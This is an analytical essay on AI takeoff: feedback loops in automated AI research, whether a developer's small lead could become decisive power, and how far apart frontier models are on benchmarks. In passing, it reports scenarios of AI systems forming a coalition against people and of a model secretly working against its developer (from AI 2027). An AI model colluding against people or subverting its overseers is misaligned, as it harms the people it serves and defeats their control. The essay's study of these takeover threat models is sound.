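Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to keep itself going. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own comparison of 9% with 15% implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two.

Much of the difference can depend on how research effort is defined. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported was in their own work, but research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster engineers don't supply. If staff account for a third of research costs, about their share in one published estimate of the cost of training models, a fourfold gain in their work multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. That is 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the threshold requires.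 If the gain is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the feedback loop is about a tenth as strong as the threshold requires. On these assumptions, the model gives the same range as Naam's.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far human labour and computing can replace each other. If good AI researchers could make the same progress with fewer experiments, for example by choosing better ones, the one-third share would understate their effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that attempts to measure this substitution have been inconclusive.

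Naam also has arguments that don't rely on the model. Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, lists them in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each rise in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress needs exponentially more chips and money, and there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from the rising cost of each unit of progress, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

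The most direct reply is a METR report on Anthropic, described by Noahpinion, which found that the company's progress did speed up in late 2025 and that growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because the report uses Anthropic's private capability index and other unpublished data.

Even if METR is right, faster progress doesn't show that the threshold is near. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, explains that progress can speed up from year to year even when each comparable improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the work done per year grows faster still. Burtsev likewise holds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. METR's finding therefore weakens Naam's claim that nothing has sped up, but does little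 to weaken his estimate of the loop's strength.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies with an analogy to mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and this year, by his account, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects a similar jump in AI research, which he argues resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, where persistence turns up many overlooked results. The analogy is strongest for tasks such as making code run faster, where a computer can check each attempt using little compute. It is weaker for new model designs, because testing whether one works at full scale takes a large training run.

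Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His estimate also describes the strength of the feedback at only one point in time. A feedback loop that is five times too weak could stay that weak for decades, or it could cross the threshold in a few years if each generation of models helps researchers more than the last.

Other published views differ even more widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more and more repetition and waste, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in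 hindsight. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 8%.

### Why near-equal models are weak evidence

If feedback strength decides whether AI takes off, observers can learn little about takeoff from how similar frontier models are. Developers who share methods and copy each other's discoveries will have similar scores whether *r* is 0.7 for all of them or has just risen to 1.2 for all of them. Burtsev notes that a system which has only recently crossed the threshold is hard to tell apart from ordinary acceleration. Similar scores are strong evidence only against the possibility that one company has had strong feedback for several development cycles and little of what it learned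 has reached its rivals.

Spillover can even help cause a takeoff. In Burtsev's model, every developer can be below the threshold by itself while the group is above it. For example, suppose each gain at one of two developers leads to 0.7 of a comparable gain in that developer's next cycle and 0.4 at its rival. Either developer's gains would die out if it were alone, but together the two produce 1.1 new gains for every old one, so the effects grow.

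Burtsev also simulated three closed laboratories that shared little and three open ones that shared a lot. The first closed laboratory to reach roughly human-level AI needed about six more years to go far beyond it. The first open one needed under three, even though he assumed that the open laboratories put in a fifth less effort and that none of them was above the threshold alone. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the simulation shows only that such an outcome is possible. In it, the exchange of ideas that keeps scores close also makes takeoff faster, which is the reverse of Sacks's inference.

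Closeness between developers also doesn't show that a takeoff is coming. If each gain led to only 0.5 of a further gain at the same developer and 0.2 at its rival, the developers would stay just as close, but their gains would still die out. Companies have the evidence that could distinguish these cases, such as how much more productive their researchers become when they switch from one model to its successor, and how quickly each new model begins to help build the next. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and found no public data on the last of these.

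## The view that a small lead can become a large one

With strong enough feedback, several developers could take off together, but some would be slightly ahead. Another view is that these small differences would come to matter a great deal, because a few months' lead gives a bigger advantage the faster AI improves.

### Kokotajlo's argument from history

The best-known version of this argument is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project able to take over the world. Bostrom calls an advantage that large a "decisive strategic advantage". Kokotajlo put the chance that a project would gain one at 30% or more, whether or not the project ever used it.

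Kokotajlo started from a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected a gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo asked how long a technological lead a country needed during the real Industrial Revolution to conquer the rest of the world. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the whole world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

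No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its early inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep its secrets better than a whole economy. He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, since spying would still depend on people and institutions working at a human pace. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

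Kokotajlo gave the same answer to Hanson's point that one project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In his model, a project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most knowledge, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. He thought investors or a government could fund such a project for about five years so that it wouldn't have to sell what it knew.

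### The mistake he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time when he claimed that a leader could keep its lead. Many readers had criticized the claim, but by his account none of them noticed this error.

A leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year. If everyone starts gaining ideas ten times faster, the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

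Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. He then imagined that 90% of the front car's acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both cars. The wind represents public discoveries, which speed up both projects at the same moment, however far along each is. The distance would then grow only slightly, and the gap in seconds would shrink greatly.

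He concluded that if most progress is public, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as it was in the twentieth century to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one. He withdrew the original argument and recommended against including the post in a review of the best writing of 2019.

He still thought that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that such leads were reasonably common. He thought it would probably also be enough for a single company to make 30% of the relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He admitted to being confused, because his model implied that takeovers were hard, while history seemed to him full of rapid ones. In the discussion that followed, he said a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration.

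By then he was less interested in whether one project would dominate. He thought the most plausible catastrophe was many powerful AI systems forming a coalition and turning against people, which could happen without any developer being ahead.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the more powerful AI would. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, he wrote that the leader's competitors "will already have nearly-as-good-AGI". He inferred that a group that used its AI only in very restricted ways could not expect to change the course of events.

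Issawiki's guess at the rest of the reasoning is that the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the leader's present level, even though the leader would have advanced by then. But according to the same page, progress might be gradual up to some threshold and abrupt after it, in which case the first AI past the threshold could be much better than anything the runners-up had.

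Christiano also objected to Kokotajlo's model on economic grounds. Companies let others use their inventions for money, which they spend on inventing more. A project that kept everything to itself would have less to spend than competitors that sold their technology, so its lead would shrink. This objection is weaker for AI than for most inventions, because a developer can sell a model's answers without revealing how it built the model. It also doesn't apply to a government project funded by taxes.

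Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about states than about companies. Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied in his review that a company would not need to fight a state. He imagined a company taking over the American government from within, using AI to make its lobbying and activism far more effective.

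### Two developers on the same curve

A simple calculation illustrates both Kokotajlo's cars and Christiano's runners-up. If research speeds up tenfold and a rival is still two months behind the leader, the rival is now behind by 2 × 10 = 20 months of progress at the old pace.

How much better that makes the leader's AI depends on the growth equation from the previous section, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>. Suppose two developers have the same *k* and the same feedback strength *r*, and one follows the other at a fixed delay τ. The follower's ability today is then whatever the leader's was at a time τ ago. Dividing the leader's ability by the follower's therefore gives the factor by which the leader has grown during the last τ:

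ratio = *A*(*t*) ÷ *A*(*t* − τ)

The ratio shrinks, stays constant or grows along with the leader's percentage growth rate, depending on *r*. Solving the equation gives its exact size:

| Feedback strength | Ratio of leader to follower | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1 | (*s* ÷ (*s* − τ))<sup>1/(1−*r*)</sup>, where *s* is the time since the leader's curve started from zero | Shrinks towards 1 |
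| *r* = 1 | e<sup>*k*τ</sup> | Stays constant |
| *r* above 1 | (1 + τ ÷ *T*)<sup>1/(*r*−1)</sup>, where *T* is the time left before the leader's asymptote | Grows without limit |

With a two-month delay and *r* = 0.5, the leader is 1.44 times as capable as the follower one year after the start, 1.07 times after five years and 1.03 times after ten. If *r* = 1 and capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.12 times as capable.

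With *r* = 2 the exponent is 1, so the ratio is 1 + τ ÷ *T*. If the rival stays two months behind, the ratio is 1 + 2/24 when 24 months remain before the asymptote, which gives the leader an advantage of about 8%. That advantage grows to 33% when six months remain and 200% when one month remains.

Those ratios translate roughly into benchmark scores if *A* is efficiency, as in Ord's derivation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The leader would then be half a point ahead 24 months before the asymptote, about two points ahead at six months and about seven at one month. The ECI can't reliably detect a half-point gap, so on this curve two developers could look tied two years before the asymptote and be far apart just before it, even though the time lag between them had stayed the same.

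This makes the disagreement between Christiano and Kokotajlo partly one about timing. A follower is nearly as capable as the leader while its lag is short compared with the time AI ability takes to double, but it has less than half the leader's ability once that doubling time is shorter than the lag.

A small lead can become a large one without feedback above the threshold. If ability doubles every year and research then becomes ten times faster for some other reason, a two-month delay comes to equal 20 months of progress at the old rate. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's rises from 1.12 to about 3.2 and stays there, even with *r* = 1.

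Ord thinks this widening gap would make a "winner-take-all dynamic" more likely. He suggests that such dangers might justify measures like a monthly limit on capability growth. In the calculation above, limiting the leader's growth would also limit the ratio, because the ratio is the factor by which the leader grows during the delay.

The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's would stop rising once the feedback loop could get no shorter. With a two-month delay, it would stop at 4 if ability then doubled every month, and at about 400 if ability doubled every week. If AI eventually reached a ceiling, the follower would get there two months after the leader, and they would be equal again. The leader might therefore have only a short time to use a large advantage.

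### What would change the delay

The argument that a small lead can become a large one depends on the follower staying a fixed time behind the leader. This delay stays fixed if each developer's research speeds up because of its own AI, since a follower two months behind then gets the same acceleration two months later. The delay shrinks if both get the acceleration at the same time. A developer helps shrink it by selling its best model to everyone, including rivals who use it for research.

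Copying can shorten the delay too, but it might not stop the ratio from growing. Suppose rivals copy every advance one month after the leader makes it, and copying doesn't speed up when research does. The delay falls from two months to one. With *r* = 2 and one month left before the asymptote, the leader is then twice as capable as its rivals instead of three times. This is why Kokotajlo's claim that leaks happen at a human pace matters, and the correction of his original argument didn't affect that claim. The ratio stays near 1 only if copying speeds up along with research, which might happen if AI also makes it easier to work out what a rival has done.

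Differences in computing power can lengthen the delay between two developers, even if their scores are tied now. Suppose two developers are equal 24 months before the asymptote, with *r* = 2, but one has 16% fewer chips. With λ = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, its *k* is about 10% smaller and it takes 11% longer to make the same progress. By the time the leader approaches the asymptote, the developer with fewer chips is nearly three months behind.

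Kokotajlo's review lists other factors that can lengthen or shorten a lead. Being known as the leader attracts talent and investment, more users supply more data, and large companies can lobby for rules that hinder competitors. Spies, departing employees and the income a company loses by keeping its inventions secret can shorten a lead. He originally judged that all these factors would lengthen a lead on balance, but that was before he added the automatic shrinkage to the list.

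### The leader's margin in AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superhuman. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and catches up partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

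In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI makes its algorithmic research ten times as fast as it would be without AI, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast. OpenBrain had reached a factor of ten in June, so DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier, as it would be if both followed the same curve with a fixed delay. During those two months OpenBrain's research ran at between 10 and 25 times the pace without AI, so DeepCent is behind by between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

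A two-month delay would have mattered much less earlier in the scenario. OpenBrain's factor was three in January 2027 and four in March, so a rival two months behind in March would have had three quarters of OpenBrain's speed. In August, a rival two months behind has only two fifths of OpenBrain's speed. AI 2027 also predicts that the delay will grow, because DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and new export controls limit its supply of chips.

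These figures come from the authors' forecasts, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. The starting margin now looks too large, since the best released models of late 2026 are only weeks apart. One author has since said that the race is closer than he had realised, though he still thinks it reasonable to guess that one company will be a couple of months ahead in a few years.

### Whether greater ability brings power

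If *A* measures efficiency, a developer three times as capable as its rival can run three times as many AI workers on the same chips. A rival with three times the chips could run just as many. Money can therefore offset a ratio of 3, unless the leader also has more chips, as OpenBrain does. Money would help less if the leader's AI could do things that no number of copies of the rival's AI could do.

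New designs also take time to manufacture. Germany in 1939 had aircraft and tanks that no country had in 1910, and it had spent years building them. An AI developer two months ahead might have plans for better weapons, but if a factory takes a year to produce them, the rival will have similar plans long before the first weapon is finished. The leader's weapons would still arrive two months earlier, but that might not be long enough to win a war.

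Ability turns into power faster in software. In *AI 2027*, American officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" through cyberattacks. Whether Christiano's runners-up could respond would depend on how good their defences had to be. A slightly weaker AI might find and repair most of the flaws in a country's computer systems, but an attacker may need only one that it missed.

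Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a slower route to power, through economic growth. It assumes that after AGI, the economy follows the same kind of curve as above, with *r* = 2. A larger economy is further along the curve and grows faster, so its share of world output keeps rising. But a group of countries that trade with one another grows like a single large economy. America produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To pull away, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might take America past half, and estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring America's share to about 70%.

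The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. If a German company used American AI to learn how to build better robots, the robots and the factory would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean giving up profitable sales. It considers the same outcome less likely for a single company, though still "strikingly plausible".

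A lead can also affect what developers do without giving any of them decisive power. In September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company and asks to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders worry that a pause would hand the lead to DeepCent, which is two months behind. OpenBrain's research is by then running at about 50 times the old pace, so its AI is far more capable than DeepCent's. But a two-month pause would still use up the entire lead if DeepCent kept going. The time a leader can spend checking its AI without losing the lead depends on how many months behind its rival is, however large the gap in ability.

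## How far apart the best models are on benchmarks

How much a small lead can grow depends on the follower's initial delay. The table uses Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026 to estimate this delay for the best released model from each of ten developers. One column divides the model's gap to the leader in points by 14 points a year, which is how fast Epoch AI finds the best score has risen since September 2024. The last column counts the months from the first release of any model at least as good to the release of the follower's model.

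| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Gap ÷ 14 a year | Months after the first model as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 months | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 months | 4.9 |
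| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 months | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 months | 6.0 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 months | 6.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 months | 16 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were within three weeks of each other, and no other company was within four months of them. The next six companies were within two months of one another.

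The gap on a single date can mislead, though. Google set the record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. By the following September, its best entry was from Flash, its line of smaller and faster models, and Google looked about five months behind. Two months later, Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Artificial Analysis index.

Both leaders have also released stronger models since. In September, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At a rate of 14 points a year, that two-point gap gave OpenAI a lead of about seven weeks. By late November, their successors had tied at 174.

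That score is higher than the old rate implied. Epoch AI's trend line projected about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval reaching up to 174, so the new models arrived roughly five months early. Some of the jump may come from changes to the index. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. The first GPT-4 scored 126 in the September data and 122 in Globaia's November chart.

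However, METR found a similar change of pace at one company, Anthropic. According to the same page, its models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since. At 29 points a year, a two-point gap is a lead of less than four weeks.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

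In eight of the 17 changes of top model in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI replaced its own model with a better one, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the days in that period. From September 2024 to June 2026, it lost the lead only twice before Anthropic took over, both times to Google, for 16 days and 23 days. Globaia counts 12 changes of leading company on the refitted index up to November 2026.

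Sacks cited frequent overtaking as evidence that no company was pulling far ahead. On this index, OpenAI had lost the lead only once in the eleven months before his post. His conclusion still holds, because rivals were able to catch up even after OpenAI had led for long periods. On the last day of each of OpenAI's three runs in the lead after September 2024, its closest rival was behind by 0.9, 3.4 and 4.0 points, respectively. The 4.0-point gap equals more than three months of progress at the usual rate, and Anthropic closed it with a single release.

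Even nine changes may be too many, because five had margins of less than two points and the 90% intervals for the models involved are mostly three to seven points wide. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by 0.3 points, which is far too little to show that it was the better model. But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied, since an unusual choice of benchmarks can push both scores in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a newer version of the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and compares models directly.

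### What the overall score conceals

The two models that tie at 174 differ on most individual tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new model as the better one for professional work, and Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* lists six comparisons with its rival:

| Test | Kind of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra's lead in points |
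|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in many fields | 72.8% | 78.3% | +5.5 |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 51.4% | 52.4% | +1.0 |
| BenchCAD Core | 3D parts from drawings | 83.5% | 82.5% | −1.0 |
| FrontierCode | Modifying software | 45.6% | 44.2% | −1.4 |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal analysis | 7.2% | 15.0% | +7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 73.3% | 77.1% | +3.8 |

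The widest gap is in legal work, where GPT-6.2 Astra passes about twice as often. Any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on that test, as IBTimes UK explains. Astra's average lead across the six tests is only 2.6 points. Averaging cancels opposing advantages and dilutes those confined to a few tests. The ECI now combines more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia. If a model led by 30 points on one and tied on the rest, a simple average would put it less than 0.6 points ahead. The ECI is more complicated than a simple average, but a single unusual result changes it little for the same reason.

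The 2.6 points are weak evidence that OpenAI's model is better overall. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and thezvi describes its graphs as "somewhat selected". Some comparisons are also uneven. IBTimes UK notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covers all 122 tasks but Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in. Fable 5.2's score across all 122 tasks would be 67.4% if it had scored zero on those nine and 74.8% if it had scored full marks, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true lead on this benchmark could be anywhere from 3.5 to 10.9 points.

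Larger gaps have appeared between models that were only months apart in overall capability. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, both with the standard harness. The two models were between four and five points apart on the ECI, or about four months of progress. They were released six weeks apart, so the gap reflects some ordinary progress as well as the difference between the two companies.

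The leader can also change with the subject. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its index for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI was seven weeks ahead overall, but if software scores rise about as fast as the main index, Anthropic was two and a half months ahead in software. The software score is probably more relevant to who can speed up AI research most, since so much of that research consists of writing and running code.

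Not all indexes show this lead. In September, the same two models tied at 53 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index and also tied on its separate index for coding agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An overall score depends on which tests it includes, and two reasonable selections can produce scores that differ by more than the gap between the leading models.

### Why one number works at all

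Benchmark results can be combined into a single score because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared the scores of 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that either score fully predicts the other. For the nine models that also had scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the correlations between pairs of tests ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. A single common factor accounts for about 82% of the variation across the three tests.

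That factor is often called general capability, but part of it reflects release date. Amin's models came out between June 2024 and March 2026, and the newer ones tend to be better at everything. The correlations would therefore be lower among models from the same month, which are the ones a user or an analyst of the race wants to compare. The sample is also very small, at nine models, and both correlations with the coding test fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

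After the common factor is removed, scores still differ by developer. For a given coding score, Google's models did 5.5 points better on the science questions than the overall trend predicted, and Anthropic's did 6.9 points worse. Epoch AI found a similar second factor in its own benchmark data and named it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

These leanings can differ between models from the same company, and even within one model depending on how long it computes. Amin finds that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 13 points below the trend in science and Claude Opus 4.6 about three points above it. The difference more likely reflects Opus being the larger model than a swing toward coding followed by a recovery, as Amin suggests, because Anthropic released Opus twelve days before Sonnet. Letting GPT-5.4 compute for longer on each question raised its science result by about eight points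 relative to the trend, without any retraining.

### Ceilings and steep slopes

A gap in percentage points means different things at different heights. The statistical method behind the ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steep there and almost flat near 0% and 100%.

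For example, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 stands at 150.0, GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and Fable 5 at 162.5. A curve that passes through 10% for Opus 4.5 and 88% for Fable 5 has a steepness of about 0.33 and predicts 67% for GPT-5.5, somewhat below its actual score. On a test this steep, a lead of about four ECI points (a little over three months) is enough to explain the 13-point gap.

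On the same curve, two models that are two ECI points apart would score about 42% and 58% on a test exactly at their level. On a test where the weaker model scored 97%, the stronger one would score 98.4%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of about 17 points in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

Amin sees this compression in the coding results. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of one another, while their science scores spanned 9.1 points. This contrast overstates the compression, because models picked for their high coding scores will have similar coding scores. The best models also scored only around 80%, which is a ceiling only if many of the remaining tasks are impossible or have faulty answer checks. Such faults do put the ceiling below 100% on many benchmarks. If 3% of the answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would score 97%,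 and a model that scored 99% would have learned some of the mistakes.

Benchmark ceilings make frontier models look more alike than they are. The ECI corrects for this by giving more weight to tests that still separate the models, but fewer of these tests remain at the top of the scale, which may be why its estimates for recent leading models are imprecise. The 90% interval is 3.4 points wide for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 points wide for Fable 5, and 6.4 points equals about five and a half months of progress.

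### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in its score, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that gets 95% of them right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 198), or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.2 points, because both scores have error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the two scores would have to be more than four points apart. A lead of two points, or four questions, is very weak evidence that one model is better.

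This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. If each model gets ten wrong and six of those are shared, their results differ on only eight questions, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.4 points. A two-point gap would still be too small to show that one model is better.

The errors are larger on tests with fewer or harder questions. Epoch AI's corrected top tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so Fable 5's 13-point lead amounts to about six problems. The standard error of that lead is about eight points if we treat the two results as independent. The lead is probably real, given what else is known about the two models, but this test alone would not establish it.

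Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives margins of error, which few launch announcements do. On Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 65.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 45.3% and GPT-5.5 40.8%, each with a margin of a little over six points. The margin on the difference between two scores is about nine points, so Fable 5 is clearly ahead of both, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. So could the 0.7-point lead that GPT-5.3 Codex, an older model, has over GPT-5.5.

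Rankings by subject are the least reliable. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on the GDPx benchmark but find it weak at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 fields, or about 19 per field if they are evenly divided. If each task is simply passed or failed, a score of 50% on 19 tasks has a standard error of more than 11 percentage points. The software finding deserves some trust mainly because Lee found the same weakness in the model's predecessor using different tests.

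Combining many benchmarks reduces chance errors of this kind, which is the best argument for using an overall index to judge which models are ahead. A small lead on one test is often neither real nor important, but a large, repeated lead in one field can be both and still barely change the index.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are available to governments and small companies that could never train such models, so the lag between these models and the frontier limits how long only a few actors have a capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, which include most of the best recent open-weight ones, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

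Observers who want to know whether the lag is shrinking can reach opposite answers from the same data. The next table applies the method of the first one to successive record-holders among open-weight models in Epoch AI's September data:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Points behind the best model | Months after the first model as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
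| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The lag has fallen from nearly seven months in late 2025 to little more than four, but it is still four times as long as it was with DeepSeek-R1. In points, the gap grew tenfold between July 2024 and June 2026, then halved in a month. Part of that growth occurred because the frontier rose faster. The scores also have errors of several points, which matter most for the early one-month lags.

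Measuring the lag only on release dates understates how far behind the followers are, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. The day before Kimi K3 came out, the best open-weight model was at a level the frontier had first reached almost eight months earlier. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months, or to somewhat more if one counts from the later publication of its weights.

Averaging the lag over all days removes most of this sawtooth pattern. On the same data, the average lag was about four months from late January to late July 2025, about six over the following half-year, and about six and a half from then until Kimi K3's release. From that release to 1 September, it was about five. On this measure, open-weight models fell further behind after DeepSeek-R1 and have caught up somewhat with one strong release, K3. Sacks's description of K3 as "at or near the frontier" is generous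 on the ECI, since at launch K3 was about as far behind the leader as Google's best model was.

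## What is gained by choosing the right model for each task

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on the same 20, choosing between them gains nothing. If they never fail on the same question, someone who always picked the right model would score 100%. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on about four questions (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), and perfect choice gives about 96%. Models with nearly equal scores on an index could fit any of these cases, so testing whether the choice between them matters requires comparing their answers question by question.

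### What perfect choice would gain

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on every question of 16 benchmarks, which cover coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, following instructions and work by agents. A model's answers vary from run to run, so on any given question it has some probability *p* of being right. Oracle selection takes the model with the highest *p* for each question:

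oracle score = the average, over all questions, of the highest *p* among the models

The selector knows which model is most likely to succeed, but not which attempt will.

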